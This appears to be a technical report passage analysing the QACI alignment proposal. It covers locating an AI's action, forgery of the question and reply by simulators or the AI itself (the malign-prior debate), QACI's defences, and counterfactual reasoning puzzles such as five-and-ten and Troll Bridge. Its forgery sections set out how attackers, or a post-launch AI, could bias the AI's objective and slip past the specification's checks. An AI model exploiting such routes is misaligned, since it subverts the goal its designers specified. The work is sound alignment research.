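| Tied pair | 01110100 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

SimilarPasts, the safeguard against side effects, works when the blob is random, as the question is. The tied pair then loses weight because it produces two worlds that occur on no branch. The safeguard fails when the blob is computed, as the action is. The only world that counts for either pair is then the one in which the "replacement" is the original 01, so SimilarPasts gives both pairs the same score, even though they give different results when the AI writes 11.

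The choice between them then depends on simplicity and running time, which favour the plain pair when there are eight cells. In real physics, the simplest description of "everything else" is less obvious. Writing a 1 into a memory cell may put charge there. A remainder could record the charge in every other part of the chip, or it could record the chip's total charge and the charge in all but one of those other parts. With the second kind of remainder, writing the bit also takes charge away from the part left out. Leake and Persson don't discuss this case.

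To judge an action, the specification would also have to run the changed world forward to see whether the lamp is on at noon. The general formalism assumes a function that returns the futures of any world-state. Leake and Persson also sketch one such function, based on a quantum Turing machine, but it doesn't work for this purpose. It measures the degree to which state $\omega_2$ lies in the future of $\omega_1$ by multiplying how strongly the universe's evolution from its initial state reaches $\omega_1$ at some step by how strongly that same evolution reaches $\omega_2$ at a later step, so a state that the evolution never reaches has no future.

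Even when both actions occur, the definition can fail to distinguish them. Suppose a quantum coin decides the AI's bit, so that one branch has a 1 at 11:59 and another has a 0. The later states include all those the universe reaches from its beginning, whether or not they come from the branch in question, so both branches get the same futures in the same proportions. The lamp is therefore on equally often after either bit, and the two actions tie. This affects QACI's answers less, because each signature depends on the question and so identifies the right branch. Starting the evolution from the changed state would fix the forward run in both cases, but SimilarPasts would still need a way to compare the history of a world that happened with the history of one that didn't.

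### The AI's options as a Cartesian frame

The program $g$ takes a blob and everything else and returns a world. Outside QACI, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, study functions of this form in general. They define a Cartesian frame over a set of worlds $W$ as a triple

$$C=(A,\,E,\,\cdot\,),\qquad \cdot : A\times E\to W$$

where $A$ contains the acts that the agent can choose from, $E$ contains the possible environments, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results when the agent does $a$ in environment $e$. For a located action, the possible blobs are the acts, the possible remainders are the environments, and $g$ is the dot.

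A small frame can be written as a table. Here cells 2–3 and cells 5–6 of the eight-cell world can each hold 01 or 11, and the other cells don't change.

| | Cells 5–6 hold 01 | Cells 5–6 hold 11 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cells 2–3 hold 01** | 10110100 (the actual world) | 10111100 |
| **Cells 2–3 hold 11** | 11110100 | 11111100 |

If the AI's action is in cells 2 and 3, the AI chooses the row and its environment fixes the column. Writing 11 then moves the world down the table, to 11110100. If the action is in cells 5 and 6, the AI chooses the column, and writing 11 moves the world to the right, to 10111100. Garrabrant and his co-authors call one such frame the dual of the other. Transposing the table turns one into the other, keeping the same four worlds but exchanging agent and environment.

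The ambiguity in the two-bit blob returns as a choice between two frames, and the theory treats both as legitimate. The theory assumes that the agent can freely choose among its acts. Every way of dividing the world into agent and environment yields a frame, so someone has to choose a division first. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes frames as a dualistic carving of the world in which the agent is still embedded. That description is fair, since every entry in the table is a complete world that includes the AI's bits.

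Frames can at least expose some wrong choices of where the AI's action is located. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to describe worlds more coarsely and then merge any acts that have the same outcome in every environment. Suppose we describe each world only by whether the lamp is on. If the action is the register that drives the relay, writing a 1 turns the lamp on when the fuse is sound but not when it is blown, while writing a 0 leaves the lamp off either way. The two acts have different outcomes, so the AI has two real options. If the action is the log entry, writing a 1 has the same outcome as writing a 0 in every environment, so the two acts merge and the frame describes an agent with only one option.

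A designer could use this test to reject the log file. The test would not be enough to single out the register, because the wall switch and the fuse box also affect the lamp. A location that captures only half of the AI's output passes too. The theory treats that half as a subagent that acts jointly with the other half, as one player acts with the rest of a team.

Perhaps no further theory will pick out the right frame, because there may be no fact about which one is right. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent at all depends on commitments an observer brings to it, including where the agent's boundary lies. In their example, a learning algorithm reads its observations through a neural network. The agent could include the whole network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers, and quantities such as the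 optimal policy can change with the choice. Whether a system is the source of its own action also depends on which variables go into the causal model. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The paper instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing and holds that genuine agency arises only in the highest.

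A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute to locate an action. Even a perfect test for agency might show only that the computer in the corner is an agent and the lamp is not. The designer would still have to choose which of the computer's registers, buffers or log files to treat as the action. If Abel and colleagues are right, the physics doesn't determine that choice, so the designer has to write it into the specification.

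## What happens if the specification finds the wrong place, or a forged one?

A search over every program that can read a blob out of a universe will find wrong places along with the right one. Leake distinguishes two kinds of mislocation. A naive mislocation is an accident, such as matter that randomly fluctuates into the right pattern (a "boltzmann blob"). In an adversarial mislocation, another agent arranges its surroundings so that the search reads out a blob there that serves the agent's purposes.

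Leake hopes that finding the wrong place by accident won't matter much, because places picked at random should add noise to the average without biasing it, whereas a forger's blobs all bias it in the same direction.

### What noise and forgeries do to the average

Suppose the AI has to choose between a good action and one that an attacker wants. The numbers here are only illustrative. At the true location, the person's reply scores the good action 0.9 and the attacker's action 0.2. Accidental locations hold 30% of the total weight and score both actions 0.5. Forged locations score the good action 0 and the attacker's action 1. If the true location has weight $t$, the forgeries have the remaining $0.7-t$, and the averages are

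$$\text{good}=0.9t+0.15,\qquad \text{attacker's}=0.2t+0.15+(0.7-t)=0.85-0.8t$$

The good action wins only if $1.7t>0.7$, so the true location needs more than about 0.41 of the total weight.

| Weight of the true location | Weight of the forgeries | Good action | Attacker's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

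With weights of 0.4 and 0.3, the attacker wins even though the true location outweighs the forgeries, because the forged scores span the whole scale from 0 to 1 while the honest ones are only 0.7 apart. If the honest reply had also given 1 and 0, the threshold would have dropped to 0.35. Plain averaging therefore rewards exaggeration, and an answerer who admits that the attacker's action has some merit makes it easier for the attacker to win.

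The scores are bounded, which limits how much a forgery can shift the average. Without a cap, a forgery with a billionth of the weight could give one action a score of a trillion and add 1,000 to that action's average. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* already clamped the scores for this reason.

The noise didn't affect the comparison because it gave both actions the same score. Even if accidents held 99% of the weight and the true location 1%, the good action would still score higher, 0.504 to 0.497. But the AI can only guess at these scores, and its errors could easily be larger than the 0.007 gap.

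Real noise might also raise some actions' scores more than others'. There are about $10^{301{,}030}$ possible actions a million bits long. If a thousand accidental scoring functions gave every action an independent random score between 0 and 1, the chance that a particular action got at least 0.9 from all of them would be $10^{-1000}$, so about $10^{300{,}030}$ actions would do so. Suppose there are no forgeries, and accidents hold 70% of the weight and the true location 30%. If the good action gets 0.9 from the true location and an average of 0.5 from the accidents, its overall score is 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62. An action that gets only 0.2 from the true location but at least 0.9 from every accident has an overall score of at least 0.06 + 0.63 = 0.69. This may be too pessimistic, since an accidental reply has to evaluate to a scoring function before it counts, and the simplest scoring functions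 give every action the same score. One suggestion in the 2022 sketch is to ask about each pair of actions in both orders and trust a preference only if the two answers agree, which might cancel some of the noise.

The rescaling that Leake and Persson apply to replies can also amplify noise. If a wrong question location leads to only one spurious reply, with a weight of $10^{-12}$, rescaling gives that reply the location's full weight. Excluding wrong locations therefore depends almost entirely on the question and the observations.

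### Agents inside the hypotheses

Would forgeries ever hold as much as 30% of the weight? Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that agents inside the hypothesized universes could capture a simplicity-weighted prior, and Xu (2020) spelled out the steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Their argument is about using the Solomonoff prior to predict what comes next after some given data.

The prior penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time. A short program that predicts what a certain person will type next could therefore simulate our whole universe from the beginning and read off the keystrokes. Another could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

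Either program needs a rule for reading its output from the simulation. Xu's example is a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control that program's output by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight, but the inhabitants of a simpler universe could work out which features of their universe the shortest programs read, and write their messages there. They would predict our data correctly to preserve those programs' weight, and then give a false prediction at a decision they cared about.

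Xu estimates that the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading a cell might take 16 bytes in total, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for such a universe. The data that somebody would feed in before an important decision comes to at least a megabyte, so a program of that size could easily contain a universe with agents in it. The agents can also concentrate their efforts on the cases they care about, which Xu guesses would be only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and one decision in a thousand. This gives them an advantage of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ in those cases, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length.

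QACI looks like an attractive target. Xu discusses Christiano's "hail mary", in which a desperate humanity could use the prior to construct a utility function for the entire future. Xu expects the result to represent some simulated universe instead. QACI looks for a particular person's reply, but the stakes are as high. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* starts from a case even closer to QACI, in which people use the prior to predict the output of a human who thinks for a year in a sealed room. In 2022 Leake also conceded that the many sums over all programs left "a lot of room for demons in the solomonoff prior".

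QACI's discount for time makes capture harder. The discount grows with the square of the number of steps, so a forgery that appears a million times later than the genuine file loses a factor of $10^{12}$, or 40 bits. This is about what Xu's agents gain by concentrating. The Solomonoff prior has no such discount, so under it the agents could take any amount of time without a penalty.

### What the critics dispute

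Michael Cohen questioned whether a civilization is the simplest way to describe important data. His debate with Christiano in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* centered on whether a program could focus on important decisions directly, without simulating a civilization or having any reason to deceive anyone. Christiano asked what such a program would look like. He also described how a civilization could achieve this focus by simulating other civilizations, finding the data to which they apply the prior, and weighting each case by how much it would gain from corrupting the prediction.

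The outcome depends on whether "a channel that some civilization controls" is a shorter description than "an important prediction". If it is, civilizations control every important prediction, but if it is longer by more than a few bits, they control only a tiny fraction. A reviewer of Xu's post complained that nobody had tried to count the universes full of such agents or the people who would use the prior, even though the conclusion depends on both numbers.

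In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter later addressed a wider set of worries, most of them involving a subroutine inside an advanced AI that learns to imitate people. An imitator can learn from records of real behaviour, but QACI has no record of the person's answer because nobody ever asked them the question.

That absence of feedback also matters for an objection that John Wentworth raised in a review of Xu's post. With enough data, the Solomonoff prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents that sacrifice accuracy for influence eventually lose their weight. Wentworth noted that this guarantee fails when the world depends on the predictor's own output, and expected the problem to disappear once somebody had a good theory of embedded agency. Christiano disagreed. He replied that the attackers need only an important decision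 on which nobody gets feedback, and the ability to recognize it. Every QACI question is such a decision. (Christiano nevertheless thought the prior's malignness unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.)

Another objection is that nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, including agents in a computable universe. For this reason, nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubted that such agents could search for the people who use it. One reply to the post was that an attacker needs only a more efficient algorithm than the one under attack, and that such differences in efficiency are common. The objection is even weaker against QACI, because its AI would only make educated guesses about the sum, and an attacker would have to anticipate those guesses rather than the exact result.

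Vanessa Kosoy, another reviewer, traced the attackers' advantage to dualism. A dualist predictor's hypotheses have to explain its own stream of observations, so each needs a bridge rule connecting the universe to that stream. The true hypothesis needs a complex bridge rule, because the rule has to single out one computer among all the matter in the universe. Simulators would target that computer and could display its observations wherever their own universe is easiest to read, so their bridge rule would be simple. Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has no bridge rules, which Kosoy expected to remove the attackers' astronomical advantage but not the attackers themselves.

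Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to partly accept the argument for a similar reason. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that the predictor is running on a computer, so the data could equally come from the inside of a star. A hypothesis in which simulators target decision-makers can explain in few bits why the data comes from a decision-maker. Wyeth also quotes Wei Dai's argument that if a civilization builds a trillion reconstructions of our planet, and each one takes about as many bits to describe as the original, the copies together outweigh the original by a factor of a trillion, or 40 bits.

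But Wyeth lists many things the attackers would need. Their universe has to have simple physics, life there has to evolve quickly, and its descendants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have the computing power to do it. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice, but that the argument contains no obvious logical mistake. In February 2026, Wyeth's post was still the latest entry in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a catalogue of the debate.

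Kosoy's diagnosis still applies to QACI. Although QACI's hypotheses are whole universes with no stream of observations attached, its location programs reintroduce bridge rules. The program that reads the question from a laptop has to describe how the laptop stores bits, while a forger can lay out the same bits in whatever form is easiest to read. Taking an embedded agent's view of the world therefore doesn't protect a goal that still has to find particular strings in it.

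Rival forgers might get in each other's way. Suppose the true location and the noise hold 0.3 of the weight each, and four forgers hold 0.1 each. The good action scores 0.9 at the true location, every other action scores 0.2 there, and the noise gives every action 0.5. If each forger gives 1 to its own favourite action and 0 to everything else, the good action averages 0.42 and each favourite averages 0.31. The good action wins even though the true location holds much less than the 0.41 it would need against a single forger. But if the forgers agree on a compromise that all four score at 0.8, the compromise averages 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.32 = 0.53 and wins. Xu thinks that agents in different universes might cooperate without any contact, by reasoning about one another, and admits that this leads to "much weirdness".

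### QACI's defences

Leake and Persson rely on several safeguards. The signature on the reply rules out accidental matches. Because signatures are slow to compute, a location program would also need a lot of computation to invent a short reply such as "score the attacker's action 1" and sign it. The AI shouldn't be able to compute signatures, but a successor with quantum computers or an alien civilization might.

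Preferring early matches protects against later forgeries, such as an AI filling the future of the altered world with signed replies. It doesn't protect against a hostile AI that somebody launches during the week the person is writing. Leake lists this as an open problem.

The rule also has a gap, because it compares only matches that the same pair of programs can read. A later copy in a more readable format counts as a separate location and competes on total weight. If each bit saved doubles a location's weight, a format that saves 20 bits multiplies the weight by about a million, which compensates for the copy being a thousand times further away in time.

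Forgery takes more work because the question has to lie between the two observations. A universe without anything like Wikipedia doesn't qualify, and neither does a copy of the question file on its own. But forgers on Earth could copy the question file and both observations.

Distant aliens have nothing to copy, but Leake worries that they could use quantum randomness to try every possible string at once, each on a different branch of their universe. A longer question blob would not protect against this. The aliens would produce the right $n$-bit file on only $2^{-n}$ of their branches, but if the genuine file also comes from a quantum measurement, it has that content on only $2^{-n}$ of Earth's branches, so the two factors cancel. It is harder to judge whether aliens could forge the observations, because Wikipedia is the product of a long history rather than a measurement. Leake asks for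 someone with a better grasp of physics to look into this. Leake also suspects, but isn't sure, that an observation which fetches its contents from the world on demand might be harder to forge.

Leake originally wanted a stricter causal order, with the AI identified by a blob of its own that had to come after the user's answer. In the finished version, the second observation stands in for the AI. That observation must lie in the future of the question more than the question lies in its future, a test that Leake calls "a bit hacky". The test doesn't constrain the reply, so only the signature and the preference for early matches guard against a reply forged after the AI's launch.

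The last defence is meant to limit the harm from forgeries that get through. Leake and Persson consider replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, to make it harder for scoring functions to threaten one another. Otherwise, a forger might choose scores that hurt everyone else in the hope of winning concessions in the compromise. Leake also lists giving less weight to extreme ratings, or giving each scoring function a limited number of votes to divide among the actions. These rules change how a forger can use its share of the weight, but they don't remove that share.

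Leake also hopes that the answerers will devise a decision theory that removes the threat from forgeries. A commenter on Wyeth's post had a similar hope, and suggested that simulators have no reason to attack an agent that would never do what they want. Another commenter replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply a decision theory, and that a captured prior supplies false ones. In QACI, a better decision theory would improve the genuine replies, but it would not reduce the weight of the forged ones unless the forgers foresaw it and so didn't attempt the forgery.

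### Tying the question to the AI's action

Neither Leake nor Persson works out whether tying the question's world-state to that of the AI's action would keep out forgeries, so the four cases below are this report's own analysis. They assume that the specification can find the AI's action and that a question location gets no weight unless the action lies in its future.

#### A forged question with no copy of the AI

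Suppose a forger supplies the observations, the question and a signed reply, but never runs the AI. No action follows the question, so the requirement excludes the forgery. It also excludes nearly all accidental matches.

Removing only the accidents would not have made the good action win when the true location had a weight of 0.4 and the forgeries 0.3, because the accidents affected both actions equally. But if half of the forged weight came from places with no AI, the attacker's action would lose 0.15 and the good action would win.

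The rule has to be strict about what counts as the action. The observations contain the AI's code, so a forger who has copied them has the code too. If the specification takes the action to be whatever bits follow the code, a file that nobody ever runs will pass. The specification would have to find the code running and producing the output. That makes forgery harder, but probably not much harder for a civilization that is already tampering with other universes.

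#### A question forged by the AI after its launch

Suppose the AI, or a successor it builds, fills the world with copies of the question that are easier to find than the original. These copies come after the AI's action, so they fail the requirement. But the AI can get around this by running itself again after each copy.

A stronger rule would require that no run of the AI comes before the question. Any question the AI forges in its own world would break this rule, because the original launch came before it, and no amount of power over the future can change that. The link helps most here, and the rule comes close to the order Leake originally wanted.

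Under the stronger rule, the designers disqualify the genuine question if they test the finished AI even once before they generate the question file. The search also has to detect an earlier run in whatever form it took. An AI can still build a simulation in which the history starts afresh, and a location program that reads only the simulation would find no earlier launch.

#### A rival somewhere else

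A rival on another planet could write a forged question there while people on Earth run the real AI. The basic requirement achieves little here, because a world-state in QACI covers the whole universe. A state with the forged question on the rival's planet can therefore lead to a later state with the real AI's action on Earth, even if no signal ever passed between the two planets.

The specification would have to require influence as well as order. The designers copy the question file into the mathematics that they give the AI, so a different file would have led to a different input. Counterfactual insertion can test for this by replacing the supposed question with other random strings, running each world forward and checking whether the AI's input changes to match. The genuine file passes this test, but a file on a distant planet fails, as does a stolen copy on Earth that the designers never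 used.

This test also rules out a rival who tries every string on different branches but relies on Earth to run the AI. The rival gets the right $n$-bit file on $2^{-n}$ of the branches, and Earth independently gets the same file on $2^{-n}$ of those, so both have it on $2^{-2n}$ of all branches. Even then, changing the rival's file would not change Earth's. To pass, the rival would have to build a copy of the AI and feed it the forged file.

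#### A simulation of everything

A powerful enough forger could simulate the designers, the question, the AI and its action together, and interfere only with the reply. The events would be in the right order, no earlier run of the AI would appear in the simulated history, and a change to the question would reach the simulated AI's input. The link can't rule out such a forgery, because all the relations it checks actually hold in the simulation.

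The forgery then counts for less only if the programs that find it have lower weights. A program that reads a simulated laptop has to decode the forger's computer first, and the simulation probably comes late in the forger's universe, both of which would lower the program's weight. But the forger can choose an easily decoded format and run many copies. In Wei Dai's example, the copies are physical reconstructions, which need no extra decoding.

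Leake and Persson suggest asking for a utility function over worlds, so that the AI disregards hijacked simulations. This would work against a simulation with an honest reply. If the forger switches the simulation off as soon as the AI has answered, every action leads to the same short future there and scores the same, so the AI's choice depends only on what its actions do in the real world.

Scoring worlds instead of actions would not work when the forger writes the reply, which is the case that matters. The AI's output is part of the simulated world, so the forger can supply a utility function that assigns 1 to worlds where the output is the attacker's action and 0 to all others. The forgery then influences the AI's choice as strongly as it did under action scoring.

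The specification could also multiply each location's weight by how much of the future the action controls there. That would shrink the weight of a simulation that ends right after the output. But a forger with a large universe could connect the simulated AI's output to a large part of it, which would give the simulation more weight than Earth.

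## What would it mean for a deterministic AI to have acted differently?

Suppose the specification has identified the right register in the right universe, and nobody has forged anything. The AI still runs a fixed program on a fixed input. In the universe of the 10-bit program from the lamp example, the AI writes a 1 at 11:59, and the 1 follows from that program just as the state of the fuse does. A universe that comes from the same program but has a 0 in the register is a contradiction, like a multiplication table in which 7 × 8 is 54, yet the specification still has to give the 0 a value.

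"If the AI had written a 0" can mean at least three things. A designer can assume it as a premise and prove what follows, treat it as evidence and work out how probable each outcome is, or overwrite the register with a 0 and calculate what happens next. These methods can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Proving what an action leads to

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a deterministic agent inside a deterministic world. Both are short programs. The world's program calls the agent's program and returns a utility, and the agent can read the code of both. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form

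$$\text{if I output } a,\ \text{the utility is } u$$

and then outputs the $a$ that goes with the largest $u$ it has found.

All but one of these premises are false, since the AI outputs only one action. This looks like a problem because in ordinary logic a false premise implies every statement. If the AI writes a 1, then "if it writes a 0, the lamp is off" and "if it writes a 0, the lamp is on" are both true.

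Slepnev argues that the false premises do no harm. Suppose the agent proved that some action was worth a trillion when it was worth 5. It would then take that action, making the premise true, so the world would have to return a trillion. But the world would return 5, so the agent would have proved a falsehood. An agent whose proof system proves only truths therefore never overrates the action it takes. It also can't derive a contradiction from an action before it chooses, because it could then prove any utility for that action. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* says the untaken actions look like "consistent descriptions of possible worlds, even though they are not".

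But this argument doesn't rule out underrating an action, because an agent that underrates an action won't take it, and then nothing happens that could prove the agent wrong. A commenter on Slepnev's post illustrated this with an agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs. Action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but a faulty module assigns 99% probability both to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1.

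### The five-and-ten problem

The same thing can happen with valid proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant give it the following program, in which $A$ is the agent's output and $U$ is the number of dollars it gets.

```
Agent:
  search for a proof that (if A = 5 then U = x) and (if A = 10 then U = y),
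      where x is greater than y
  if the search finds one, output 5
  otherwise, output 10

Universe:
  return whatever number the agent outputs
```

If the search runs long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though it seems that the search should fail and the agent should take the ten.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$. Let $P$ be the statement "if $A = 5$ then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$". Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent's search then succeeds, so the agent outputs 5 and gets 5 dollars, which makes the first half of $P$ true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't output 10, and an if-then statement with a false premise is true. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's proof system can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove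 $P$, and the agent finds that proof and takes the 5 dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved the ten is worth nothing, and the proof is valid only because the agent rejects the ten. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent has made no logical error.

The example is slightly contrived, because the program outputs 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. An agent that looked for any proof about both actions, starting with the shortest, would take the 10. This is because the natural proof, which derives the payoffs directly from the universe's code, is only a few lines long here.

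Benja Fallenstein first pointed out the problem of spurious proofs, and Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, built an example in which a malicious proof searcher gives an agent a valid argument for the worse action. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to.) Slepnev then shows that the problem can arise without a malicious searcher. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it concerns a branch that the agent never enters. An agent that happens to look first at actions with short proofs will then find the spurious one.

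Testing may not expose the fault. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to take the 5, which is now the right choice. An agent could pass many such tests and then fail the first time the better action is harder to analyse.

### Acting against a proof of one's own action

The universe's code shows that the ten is worth 10, so if the agent can also prove that the ten is worth nothing, it can prove that it won't take the ten. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes a rule that uses this. Before weighing its options, the agent checks whether its proof system can prove that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately.

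Suppose the system proved "if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$". It can also prove "if $A = 10$ then $U = 10$", so it can prove that the agent doesn't output 10. Under the rule, the agent would then output 10, and the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, there is therefore no spurious proof to find. Each action has only one provable value, and the agent outputs 10. Researchers often call the rule the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

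To check everything the system can prove, the agent needs an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. Nesov also gives a version without one. Suppose the natural proofs are at most 1,000 lines long and the agent searches only up to that length. Combining a spurious proof from this search with the natural proof for the same action yields a proof, slightly more than 2,000 lines long, that the agent won't take the action. So the agent first checks all proofs up to that greater length, and if it finds one showing that it won't take an action, it takes that action. This rules out spurious proofs within the range the agent searches.

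The designer has to know the length of the natural proofs in advance. A commenter objected that the length of the check is part of the agent's program, so a longer check may lengthen the proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed this was possible and replied that the designer needs a limit that still holds after the check has grown.

This is easy in the five-and-ten problem, because the natural proofs don't involve the agent's internal workings. It could be hard in a world hypothesis. Proving that writing a 1 would light the lamp requires proving that the fuse is still sound at 11:59, and the direct way to do that is to simulate the universe from its initial state to that moment. The simulation includes the AI's own computation, so if the AI spends longer checking for predictions about itself, the proof gets longer too, and the check may never catch up with the proof's length. A cleverer proof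 could leave out everything that doesn't affect the fuse, but there is no guarantee of finding one.

The rule also works by keeping the agent ignorant of its own decision, and people don't seem to need that. Someone who knows they will take the ten can still say what would happen if they took the five. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person whose only explanation for taking the five is "I'd have to be blind!". The explanation is absurd, but the person still takes the ten. Philosophers usually approach the conflict between predicting and deciding through cases of irrationality or bad faith. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) proposes starting with the cases that go well, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

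It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the general question of when agents maintain their properties over time. Earlier work on agents that prove things about their successors met serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* instead sketches basic results for agents that maximize expected utility, under several versions of updateless decision theory. These results are progress on whether an agent's way of deciding would last, but that is a separate question from what an untaken action would have led to.

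### Treating the action as evidence

An agent that works with probabilities can ask how likely the lamp is to be on, given that the AI writes a 0. The definition of conditional probability is

$$P(\text{lamp on}\mid \text{AI writes 0})=\frac{P(\text{lamp on and AI writes 0})}{P(\text{AI writes 0})}$$

If the AI is certain that it will write a 1, both the top and the bottom are zero, and 0/0 has no value.

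If the AI is slightly unsure which bit it will write, the division is possible, but the answer can still be misleading. Suppose the AI has settled on writing a 0, which is the wrong bit. There is an 80% chance that the fuse is sound and a 5% chance that somebody turns the lamp on at the wall, so the lamp is on at noon with a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The AI would write a 1 only if a power surge corrupted its register, which happens once in a billion runs. Such a surge always blows the fuse, so the lamp is certainly off given that the AI writes a 1. Writing a 0 therefore scores 0.04 and writing a 1 scores 0, so the AI keeps writing the 0, even though deliberately writing a 1 would light the lamp 80% of the time. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which an agent always takes the left path because it would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had driven it insane.

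Forced random exploration removes this fault. If the AI picks its bit at random in 1% of runs, it writes a 1 by chance in one run in 200. These runs far outnumber the surges, and the random choice is independent of the fuse. Given a 1, the lamp is now on with a probability of almost exactly 0.8, so the AI switches to the right bit. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use probabilities. In that paper, the agent learns about an unusual action from what happened when simpler versions of itself took it at random.

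The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary decisions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that is too sure which action it will take takes a different one.

Even then, exploration can mislead an agent. In another of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only when it happens to explore, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. The agent's experience then suggests that stealing is worthwhile. But an agent that stole as a matter of policy would look untrustworthy and be unlikely to get the job.

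A one-shot AI can't learn from earlier explorations, but it could use a quantum coin to choose its action now and then, so that every action occurred on some branch of the universe. That would partly restore SimilarPasts, the factor in QACI that penalizes replacements with side effects and fails when the replaced bits are computed. The penalty would be small, though. Suppose the AI in the eight-cell world picks its two bits at random 1% of the time. The tied pair of programs, which also changes a neighbouring cell, goes wrong for two of the four possible values. Each of those values turns up in only 0.25% of cases, so the tied pair loses about 0.5% of its score. Exploring more often would increase the penalty, but also the chance that the AI wastes its only action on a random string.

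### Troll Bridge

Demski describes a decision problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and wading through the stream instead 0.

In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent searches a very large number of proofs and takes the action with the highest provable utility, choosing the stream in a tie. The argument has these steps:

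1. Suppose PA proves that crossing is worth −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The stream is provably worth 0, so the agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing is worth 10.
3. Together, the two proofs about crossing show that the agent doesn't cross. But it does cross, and PA can verify this by working through the agent's program. PA therefore proves a contradiction.
4. Since PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing really is worth −10.
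5. So if PA proves that crossing is worth −10, then crossing is worth −10. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves this conditional.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing is worth −10.

The agent finds this proof and takes the stream. Unlike the agent that took the five, it compares the best provable value of every action, a method that normally removes spurious proofs. It avoids the bridge because it has concluded that crossing it would show that arithmetic is inconsistent.

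The decision not to cross may still be reasonable. One reader gave a saner-sounding version of the reasoning. In this version, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and so must have proved its own logic consistent. By a theorem of Gödel's, only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Demski grants that an agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross, since it can never prove that its logic is sound.

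The probabilistic version is harder to defend. The agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes, and it follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it maximizes expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the chicken rule made the agent cross. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing is worth −10. Even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing earned 10, the agent would still refuse to cross, because it regards the explosion as inevitable if it crosses.

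Another objection is that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as how it breaks ties. Demski replies that the troll's rule can change to match the agent, and that sensible behaviour shouldn't depend on such details.

Another reader argued that the agent is using the right conditional for the wrong purpose. Somebody who has read the agent's code and then sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed, and thinks the problem is that these proposals give no way to distinguish the two uses.

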